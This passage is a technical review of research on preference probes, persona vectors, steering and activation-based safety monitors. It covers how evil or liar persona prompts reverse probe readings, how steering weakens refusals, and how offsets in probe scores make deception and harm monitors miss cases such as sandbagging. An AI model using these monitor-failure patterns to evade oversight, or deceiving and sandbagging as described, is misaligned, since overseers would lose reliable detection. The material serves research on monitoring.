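They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. To turn these choices into a number for each task, they used a Thurstonian model, in which task $i$ has an average appeal $\mu_i$ (its utility) that varies from one comparison to the next with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The model then chooses task $i$ over task $j$ with probability

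$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

For instance, if the utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better-liked task 84% of the time. Gilg and colleagues fitted the utilities that made the observed choices most likely. Choices don't determine the zero point or unit of the scale, so it makes sense to correlate two personas' utilities but not to subtract one from the other.

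The probe is a linear regression that predicts a task's utility from the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. It was trained on the Assistant's choices, with no persona prompt. On Gemma, at layer 32, its predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.834 when the tasks came from a topic left out of training. A second probe, trained for comparison on the output of a separate text encoder, did worse. The encoder's output represents what a task is about but not how Gemma reacts to it.

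A probe could get this far by detecting the kinds of task that the Assistant tends to like. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. They wrote two versions of a ten-sentence biography for the model, which differed only in whether the last sentence said the character loved or disliked some subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons between such versions. They also tried prompts with conflicting tastes, such as loving maths and finding cheese tedious, on tasks such as a maths problem about cheese. The changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the changes in the model's choices.

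### The sign change under an evil persona

When Damien Kross, an evil persona who enjoys other people's suffering, replaced the Assistant, the average probe score of harmful tasks relative to benign ones rose from −4.52 to +1.15. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic. For each request, they placed a response that fulfilled it in the model's turn and applied the probe at the end of that turn.

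The text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt. Its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign. So the reversal probably depends on something Gemma computes about the tasks under the persona, not just on cruel words in the prompt. The encoder is an imperfect control, though, because it learned from the same utilities and did reverse on a different test, when a prompt told the model to lie about facts.

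The evil persona reversed the gap on harmful tasks only on Gemma, and only at the end of the model's turn. At the end of the user's turn on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, it shrank the gap without reversing it. Aura, a milder persona of an AI that believes it has experiences, also shrank the gap without reversing it.

The same probe's scores reversed more clearly on true and false statements, although its training had nothing to do with truth. Under the Assistant persona, Gemma's activations for true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than those for false ones at the end of the user's turn. When the prompt described a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, the difference became −1.84. If the scores are Gaussian, AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.10. The probe would have failed almost completely as a truth detector under the liar persona, but its scores fit the preference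 for falsehoods expected of a character disgusted by accuracy.

Both reversals are failures if the direction represents harmlessness or truth, but not if it represents whatever the active persona prefers (the persona-relative reading). A change of sign isn't enough to establish that reading, because a direction could reverse on harmful tasks and still have little to do with how the evil persona ranks tasks in general.

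### How well the probe follows other personas

Gilg and colleagues therefore measured the utilities of six further personas on Gemma: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character and Aura. They chose a varied set from 15 candidates, based on the candidates' measured preferences. Gemma has no separate place for a system prompt, so each persona's description came just before the task in the user's message.

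They then applied the Assistant's probe, unchanged, to the activations under each persona. Some personas have similar preferences to the Assistant, so a probe that predicted only the Assistant's preferences would still do fairly well on them. The right baseline is therefore the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the persona's. For the evil persona, this baseline was −0.146, while the probe's predictions correlated with the persona's utilities at +0.243.

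The evil persona prompt has probably moved the tasks along the probe's direction. Without any change in the activations, the probe's predictions could still correlate at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities if the part of those predictions unrelated to the Assistant's utilities happened to match the evil persona's tastes. But given the probe's accuracy of 0.867, that part would need to correlate at about 0.74 with the evil persona's utilities, which seems unlikely.

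Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

Still, +0.243 corresponds to only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. The probes also remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the 30 pairs that did not involve the Assistant, a probe's predictions under a new persona had an average correlation of 0.43 with that persona's utilities, but 0.674 with those of the training persona. For example, if a probe trained on the mathematician were applied to the slacker, its predictions would typically still be closer to the mathematician's tastes. The persona-relative reading therefore describes part of what these directions measure,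 and much of the rest is specific to the training persona.

More varied training data improved the probes. With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Adding contexts in which the facts and the expected answer differ improved truth probes in a similar way.

The seven probes' directions also differed widely. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09, and the highest, between the strategist and the mathematician, was 0.31. The average is still well above chance, and the probes might look more alike under a covariance-weighted cosine.

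### Steering the choices of every persona

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the Assistant's preference direction to the activations of one task's words and subtracting it from those of the other. They did this at layer 23, with a strength of up to 6% of a typical activation's length. They chose that maximum after seeing results, so the range is exploratory. Under the Assistant persona, the probability of choosing the task they added the direction to rose from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to 0.99 at the most positive. Averaged over six personas, it rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

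The evil persona also chose benign tasks when steering favoured them. This counts against the idea that the vector makes the model obey its persona prompt, since obedience would have pushed the evil persona towards harm whichever task was steered. It is harder to rule out that the vector makes a task more noticeable in the prompt without making it more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues leave open explanations of this kind.

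In open-ended conversation, the vector's effect depended on the persona. Under the evil persona, a judge's rating of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant persona, it stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active.

The vector may have made the model more willing to play the evil character, which isn't the same as strengthening the character's preferences. In the paper's example, the model was asked what makes a meaningful life. With the evil prompt but no steering, it declined to play the role. With steering, it praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". The vector also weakened refusals under the Assistant persona, where compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%.

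Adding the direction changed choices, but removing it hardly did. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it from every token at a layer, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Deleting a random direction disrupted choices more, which is surprising because a random direction normally makes up very little of an activation. The model can evidently choose between tasks without the steering direction, so its ability to steer every persona does not show that every persona normally relies on it.

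### Larger models and trained characters

On Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted utilities better than on Gemma, but steering had little effect. The largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Making the vector up to 40 times stronger produced changes between 0.05 and 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and other researchers have found that steering with a single vector has weak effects in such models.

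Gilg and colleagues also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, and the resulting model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

The paper treats this as a near-null result and suggests that training may give a model a preference structure partly separate from the Assistant's. There are two reasons for caution. First, the successful transfers between prompted personas came from Gemma, so this comparison changes the model as well as the source of the persona. Second, the probe's correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities needs a baseline. The sadist's ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so the Assistant's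 own utilities may have correlated more negatively with the sadist's than the probe did. For the evil persona on Gemma, a probe correlation less negative than that baseline counted as transfer.

Results were more favourable in a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights using Open Character Training. The probe from the original model beat the baseline for all 11. The largest gain was for a character trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, where the baseline scored −0.14 and the probe scored 0.25. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each character.

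In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". By October 2026, they claimed only that some preference information transfers. The weaker claim fits the data better, given how much each probe still resembled its training persona.

### Extracting trait directions again under each persona

Researchers have also looked for directions for character traits, such as sycophancy or assertiveness. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common automated method, which starts from a trait's name and a short description and generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of response.

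A "persona vector" represents a single trait rather than a whole character. Adding the evil vector to Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

Some evidence suggests that persona vectors survive further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits, including evil and humour, and found the vectors informative across training checkpoints and later training stages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a persona vector from a related fine-tuned variant can recover a direction that the standard method cannot extract.

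Surviving a change of persona is a separate matter. A workshop paper at ICML 2026, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, addresses it by extracting the trait vectors again while the model plays different characters. For persona $p$, with $\bar h$ standing for an average activation, the new vector is

$$v_{\text{trait},p} = \bar h_{\text{trait},p} - \bar h_{\text{opposite},p}.$$

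The paper reports that the vector changes with the persona. The persona therefore does more than shift all activations by the same amount, since such a shift would cancel and leave the vector unchanged. For instance, the model represents assertiveness differently depending on the character. These differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how steering affects behaviour and how well probes work. The paper infers that probes and steering vectors may degrade as the model moves away from the Assistant persona.

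The abstract doesn't name the models or give effect sizes, so it's unclear how serious the problem is. It would also help to know how much a vector changes when researchers extract it twice under the same persona. Part of the difference between personas' vectors could come from wording, since an assertive pirate and an assertive lawyer use different vocabulary and the method averages over their words. But vocabulary alone would not obviously explain why the differences go along with changes in steering and probe performance.

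This conflicts less with Gilg and colleagues' findings than the titles suggest. They too found that directions trained under different personas had low cosine similarities, and that a frozen probe lost much of its accuracy on a new persona. Their positive result is that the probe kept some of that accuracy. A direction can change with the persona and still keep enough of its old meaning to be useful, though how much it needs to keep depends on the use.

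In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the activation shift caused by persona prompts lay along directions they had extracted for three parts of empathy: acknowledging feelings, showing an understanding of the situation, and asking questions. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering along each direction at layer 15 generally raised the matching score. Persona prompts also changed the empathy scores substantially, but the three directions together captured only about 3% of the squared size of the activation shift.

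The 3% figure is far above chance, since three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.07%. A persona prompt also changes tone, topic and vocabulary, and there is no reason to expect most of that change to lie along directions for empathy. It is more telling that large changes in the empathy scores came with only small movements along the three directions. Even this may have a technical cause, because Ha and colleagues extracted the directions at the last token of a response but measured the personas' effect on an average over the whole response.

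Their results also show that a trait's name may cover several directions that interfere with one another. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards asking questions raised that score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. If a persona makes the model ask more questions and sympathise less, a single "empathy" direction could miss both changes. (For the Big Five personality traits, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) likewise found directions that worked well as probes but whose steering effects depended strongly on context.)

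### Measuring which persona is active

Some directions are useful because their scores change with the persona. Anthropic describes an experiment with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activations moved along the persona vector before the model started its reply, and the size of the movement predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for the default character as a whole. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model removed the responses that did not show the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for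 each role, and did the same for the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r.$$

The axis closely resembles the main direction in which the role vectors differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. So the largest difference between characters, as these models represent them, is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves a human name or an invented past.

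Lu and colleagues then tracked the model's position on the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. When the user wanted help with code or writing, the model stayed near the Assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, it moved steadily away. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from its previous reply poorly (0.10). The persona therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on momentum from earlier turns, which fits the quick swings that Lampinen and colleagues saw when two characters argued about consciousness.

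An alternative explanation is that the axis partly measures the topic or the style. A reply to a grieving user contains different words from a reply about a spreadsheet, whoever is speaking. Interventions give better evidence that the axis matters for the character. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the position along the axis and, whenever an activation fell below it, moved the activation back up to the minimum:

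$$h \leftarrow h - a\,\min(a^\top h - \tau,\ 0),$$

with $a$ scaled to length 1. Applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

None of this shows that other directions keep their meaning when the persona changes. Suppose a new persona shifts every activation by the same vector $\delta$. The position on the axis changes by $a^\top\delta$, and every score from another probe $w$ changes by the constant $w^\top\delta$, which doesn't change how the probe ranks examples. Whether the probe still ranks them correctly depends on how positive and negative examples differ within the new persona, which the position on the axis doesn't measure.

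Two of the roles make this concrete. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but that the demon prompt led to more harmful responses. Here are invented scores for a preference probe under each:

| Persona | Position on the Assistant Axis | Benign task | Harmful task | Benign minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
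| Angel | 2 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Demon | 2 | −3 | 1 | −4 |

Both scores fall by two under the angel persona and keep their order, but the order reverses under the demon persona. The axis reading is the same for both personas, so someone using the probe to detect harmless content could not tell from the axis whether to trust the probe.

Distance from the Assistant might still be a rough warning that a probe is unreliable. Across role prompts, the position of one reply on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn (|r| = 0.39 to 0.52), and positions near the Assistant end rarely led to harm. But these results concern the model's behaviour, not the accuracy of probes. To test whether probes also fail more often far from the Assistant end, as the workshop paper's abstract suggests, researchers could measure the accuracy of a frozen truth or preference probe within each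 of the 275 roles and compare it with the roles' positions on the axis.

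## Steering with the same vector under different prompts

A probe can stay accurate under a new persona even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Steering with the same vector and coefficient under several prompts tests whether the direction still shifts behaviour the same way, and how strongly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

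To compare prompts, we need a measure of the effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a trait. Let $m_k$ be the average log-odds of the trait answer over the other one when the steering coefficient is $\alpha_k$. Steerability is the slope of the least-squares line through these points:

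$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)(m_k - \bar m)}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2}.$$

Here is an invented example with one vector and two prompts:

| Prompt | $m$ at $\alpha=-1$ | $m$ at $\alpha=0$ | $m$ at $\alpha=1$ | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Instruction to show the trait | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The vector has a quarter of its original effect under the second prompt. That could be because the vector is poorly suited to this prompt, or because the prompt makes the model hard to steer with any vector. To help distinguish these explanations, Tan and colleagues also divide the old vector's slope by the slope of a vector extracted under the new prompt. This ratio, the relative steerability, would be 0.5 if the new vector had a slope of 1.

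### Short instructions around multiple-choice questions

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations at the trait answer and at the other answer. For a dataset about the belief that no humans are watching, they extracted the vector under a standard system prompt for a helpful assistant and applied it when the user's message began with "You believe you are being watched by humans" or with the opposite statement. In two harder tests, they extracted the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied it after a user message that discouraged it, and vice versa.

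Steerability in the original and changed settings had a rank correlation of 0.891 across datasets for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, so traits that were easy to steer under one prompt tended to be easy to steer under another. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. On average, the vectors steered less well after the change, especially on Qwen.

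The vectors were less reliable on individual questions, even with no change of prompt. On several datasets, steering towards the trait made the trait answer less likely for nearly half the questions. This was partly because of the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the trait answer was labelled "B" and others when it was labelled "A", although the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data.

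The more a new prompt changed the model's unsteered answers, the lower the old vector's relative steerability, but this relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen). The change in unsteered answers was a much better predictor of how closely a newly extracted vector aligned with the old one (−0.63 and −0.86). As with probes, a direction can turn considerably while the old one keeps much of its effect. Tan and colleagues consider even this weak relationship a problem, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

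### Vectors from seven kinds of training prompt

A better training prompt might fix an unreliable vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of training prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of the same sort. The prompts differed in whether they contained the answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the trait, or included five worked examples. The test questions always had the same format.

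Vectors from all seven kinds of prompt raised the average log-odds of the trait answer, and no kind was clearly best. Yet vectors from different kinds often pointed in quite different directions. Sampling noise can't explain this, because vectors from different large samples of the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, reports that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the prompt type. For many pairs of prompt types, largely the same datasets were easy to steer (correlations above 0.8). The correlations for individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while changing the answers to different questions.

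Agreement among the training differences did predict success. Each training question gives a difference $\delta_i$ between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way in datasets whose individual differences pointed more nearly along $v$. The typical difference was about twice as long as $v$ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with $v$ would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

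Some of this relationship may be due to vector length. Differences that point in different directions cancel out and leave a short vector, so a coefficient of 1 gives a smaller push. That could explain a small effect, but it doesn't obviously explain why more questions move the wrong way.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee effective steering. Training prompts with instructions or examples produced differences that agreed more closely than those from the plain format, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because the positive examples then all contain similar extra text, which affects the differences in a similar way even if they share nothing about the trait. Agreement therefore seems to be a poor guide for comparing formats, though a useful one for comparing datasets within a format.

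### Personality traits

The training prompts in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* were much richer. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explained its answers. The researchers used the answers to score each character on the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and used the explanations as a description of the character. They then gave the model each description with ten general questions and used linear regression to find directions in the activations that predicted the trait scores.

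The directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten statements, five extraverted ("I make friends easily") and five introverted ("I have little to say"), and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As the steering coefficient rose, the model's choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted.

This steering worked reliably only with a vector computed from activations averaged over the whole prompt. A vector from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, although the best evidence that a direction works as a probe came from the adjective test, which used last-token directions.

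When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect at any coefficient. Steering also had little effect on open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. The second result is less certain because the researchers had no personality score for free text and judged the answers by reading them.

### Why the best probe can be a weak steering vector

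Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions. At one end is the difference in means $\Delta$. At the other is a probe that adjusts for the covariance $\Sigma$ within each class. A single number $r$ moves between them:

$$w_r \propto (\Sigma + rI)^{-1}\Delta.$$

When $r$ is large, $\Sigma$ has no influence and the direction is the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Stronger steering usually increases all of a direction's effects, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

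In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. Probing worked best when $r$ was close to the average variance per dimension, or a few times larger, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when $r$ was between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar gap between logistic regression and the difference in means, but had compared only those two directions.

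The result for sentiment was less stable. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But the researchers had trained on long reviews and steered on short extracts. When they used the same short texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best probe and the best steering vector still differed.

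A direction can be easy to read and hard to steer with. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus some noise from the topic, and the second coordinate is a quarter of the same noise. The difference in means points along $(1, 0)$, and the noise limits its accuracy as a probe. The direction $(1, -4)$ cancels the noise exactly and classifies every statement correctly. But most of its length lies in the second coordinate, which does not depend on truth, so a push of length 1 along it moves the first coordinate by only $1/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.24$.

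If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the perfect probe has about a quarter of the steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker likewise assumed that the behaviour of real models responds only to the part of the push along the difference in means. Near the best probe, the cosine with that difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. From these numbers they predicted that the truthfulness probe would have 0.38 times the effect of the difference in means in Llama and 0.33 times in Qwen and Gemma. The measured ratios were 0.21 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.64 in Gemma.

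The geometry alone doesn't guarantee a weak effect. If the later layers in the example computed the first coordinate minus four times the second, as the probe does, steering along the probe would be about four times as effective as steering along the difference in means. The measurements suggest that these models mostly don't process truthfulness that way, though the assumption fits Gemma poorly.

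One of the study's controls comes close to testing the same vector under different prompts, though that was not the study's purpose. The original steering prompts for truthfulness began with an instruction. The control removed it and replaced the space before the answer with a line break. In Gemma, the effect of steering with the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19, measured as the change in the log-odds of the true answer over the best false one. Steering therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.75 with the original prompts and 1.21 with the changed ones. The effect fell much less in Llama (0.33 to 0.25) and Qwen (0.60 to 0.51).

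*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) concerns medical errors that a probe can detect but a fixed steering vector does not correct. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that steering can also work where decoding fails. On a task that asks for a country's capital, a steering vector made a Llama base model answer correctly 88% of the time, but applying the model's output weights to its middle-layer activations recovered the answer only 5.6% of the time.

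### Saturation, a changed baseline or a changed role

The same vector can have a different effect under a new prompt for several reasons, only some of which involve a change in what the direction does. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour are $-2 + 2\alpha$ under the original prompt. The table gives the probability of the behaviour under that prompt and four invented alternatives.

| Under the new prompt | Log-odds | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
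|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $-2+2\alpha$ | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Saturation | $3+2\alpha$ | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Lower baseline | $-6+2\alpha$ | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Weaker role | $-2+0.2\alpha$ | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| Reversed role | $-2-2\alpha$ | 12% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

**Saturation** means that the behaviour has little room left to increase. A very large coefficient can also saturate the effect by damaging the model's output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, in a simplified model, steering towards a concept makes the probability of most of its words rise, peak and then fall, as the few words most strongly tied to the concept take over. The peak comes at a different coefficient in each context, so the same coefficient could be below the peak under one prompt and beyond it under another. Increasing it slightly would then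 raise a word's probability under the first prompt and lower it under the second, even though the direction's role had not changed.

With **a changed baseline**, the vector adds as much to the log-odds as before but from a different starting point, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes. Sadeghi and Becker give a clear example, in which they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. Steering turned an extra 18% to 44% of the uncertain errors into "I don't know", depending on the model, but only 2% to 5% of the confident ones. Random directions also moved uncertain answers more easily than confident ones, though by much less.

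A baseline could also explain why the description of an extravert cancelled the steering of personality. Saturation would explain why steering towards extraversion did nothing, but not why steering towards introversion also failed. The description may have made the model so extraverted that no coefficient up to 0.4 could reverse it, and beyond 0.4 the text became gibberish. Or the vector may have stopped controlling extraversion under that prompt. The researchers recorded only which statements the model chose, but the log-odds of those choices could have distinguished the two explanations.

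**A changed role** means that later layers respond differently to the same vector. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering acts just before the output, so each unit of the coefficient adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between any two words, whatever the context. Steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues measure, would then be the same under every prompt. But when they steered Llama at layer 13 of 32, the slope changed with the prompt. A different baseline cannot change the slope in the simplified model, so the cause probably lies in how the remaining layers process the vector.

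Measurements at a single coefficient can't separate these causes. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applied the same vectors in ordinary chat and while the model used tools to work through a task. In all five combinations of model and behaviour in the main comparison, the vector looked stronger with tools than in chat at one coefficient and weaker at another. In the most extreme case, on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect with tools ranged from 0.84 to 10 times the effect in chat, depending on the coefficient.

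Pinto recommends comparing the coefficients at which the effect reaches its halfway point. With tools, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of the coefficient it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more than in chat. The largest effects were nearly equal in the two settings, so the tools mostly changed the coefficient needed to produce the effect. Neither the length of the activations nor the difference in baseline explained the pattern. This measure can also be misleading. In OLMo-2-7B, one response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the output had become incoherent. The fitted halfway point then suggested a large shift in one direction, and the raw curve a smaller one in the other, so Pinto excluded the case.

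The best evidence that a vector's role has changed would be a different slope in log-odds at small coefficients of both signs, measured on the same questions under both prompts. The questions need to match because many of them move the wrong way even under an unchanged prompt. Lampinen and colleagues reused their questions when they found that a push towards "Yes" became a push towards "No" after the chakras conversation. A lower baseline alone could not reverse the sign of the effect, though a coefficient beyond the peak might. Gilg and colleagues found no such reversal when they steered choices between tasks under six personas, including an evil one.

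## What shifting directions mean for safety monitors

A safety monitor reads activations without changing them, so a direction that steers poorly can still be useful for monitoring. But the monitor must also turn the probe's scores into decisions, and a change of persona can make those decisions wrong even when the scores still rank examples correctly.

### From a score to an alarm

A linear probe scores single tokens, while a monitor has to judge a whole message or conversation. It therefore pools the token scores into one number. The simplest method is to average them:

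$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j.$$

Other monitors take the highest score, or the highest average over any short run of tokens. An attention probe learns during training which tokens to weight most.

The best method depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared several on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. For sycophancy, the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mainly at the end. For high-stakes conversations, in which the model's reply could have serious consequences, the evidence was spread over the text. Averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774 for these conversations, while the last token gave at most 0.687.

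The developer then chooses a threshold, often the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. Deception researchers usually take those responses from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The false-alarm rate has to be low because harmful cases are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 75% of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 75 harmful ones and 999 benign ones. Developers therefore often send flagged messages to a check that uses more compute, such as a language model that reads the text.

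### The same ranking with different error rates

Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign cases and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if a persona changes the scores while the threshold stays the same.

| Change under the persona | False alarms | Detection | AUROC | Detection after resetting to 1% false alarms |
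|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.856 | 20% |
| Harmful mean falls to −3 | 1% | 0% | 0.017 | 0% |

The second and third rows are pure offsets, which AUROC can't reveal.

A developer would probably notice the upward offset, because it would trigger many more alarms, but the downward offset is much harder to notice. If it affected 5% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would fall only from 1% to 0.95%, while the monitor would miss most of the harmful messages in that traffic.

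Offsets of this size occur when developers update a model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts, set thresholds for 1% false alarms, and then replaced the model with a later version while keeping the probe and threshold. In the worst of 18 tests, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores were normally distributed and their spread did not change, that would be an offset of about 1.3 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. These tests did not involve personas, but the same arithmetic applies to persona prompts, which can also shift scores, as Sturgeon and colleagues found with their truth probe.

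A new set of tasks can be enough to push a monitor's false alarm rate above its target. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set a threshold for 10% false alarms on one part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. On the test part, the same threshold gave a rate of 18.67%.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed can also overstate how many cases a probe detects at a strict threshold, because detection there depends on the extreme scores. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the probe would detect about 71% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate. It actually detected 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% at one that flagged 2%.

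### Deception probes in new settings

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B with pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging.

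The original paper reported that the monitor achieved at least 96% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney found a mistake in the released code. The monitor scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should come from those averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all responses. With the correct threshold, detection on role-played deception fell to 73.2%. The old threshold must have been too low, so the 96% came with a false alarm rate above 1%.

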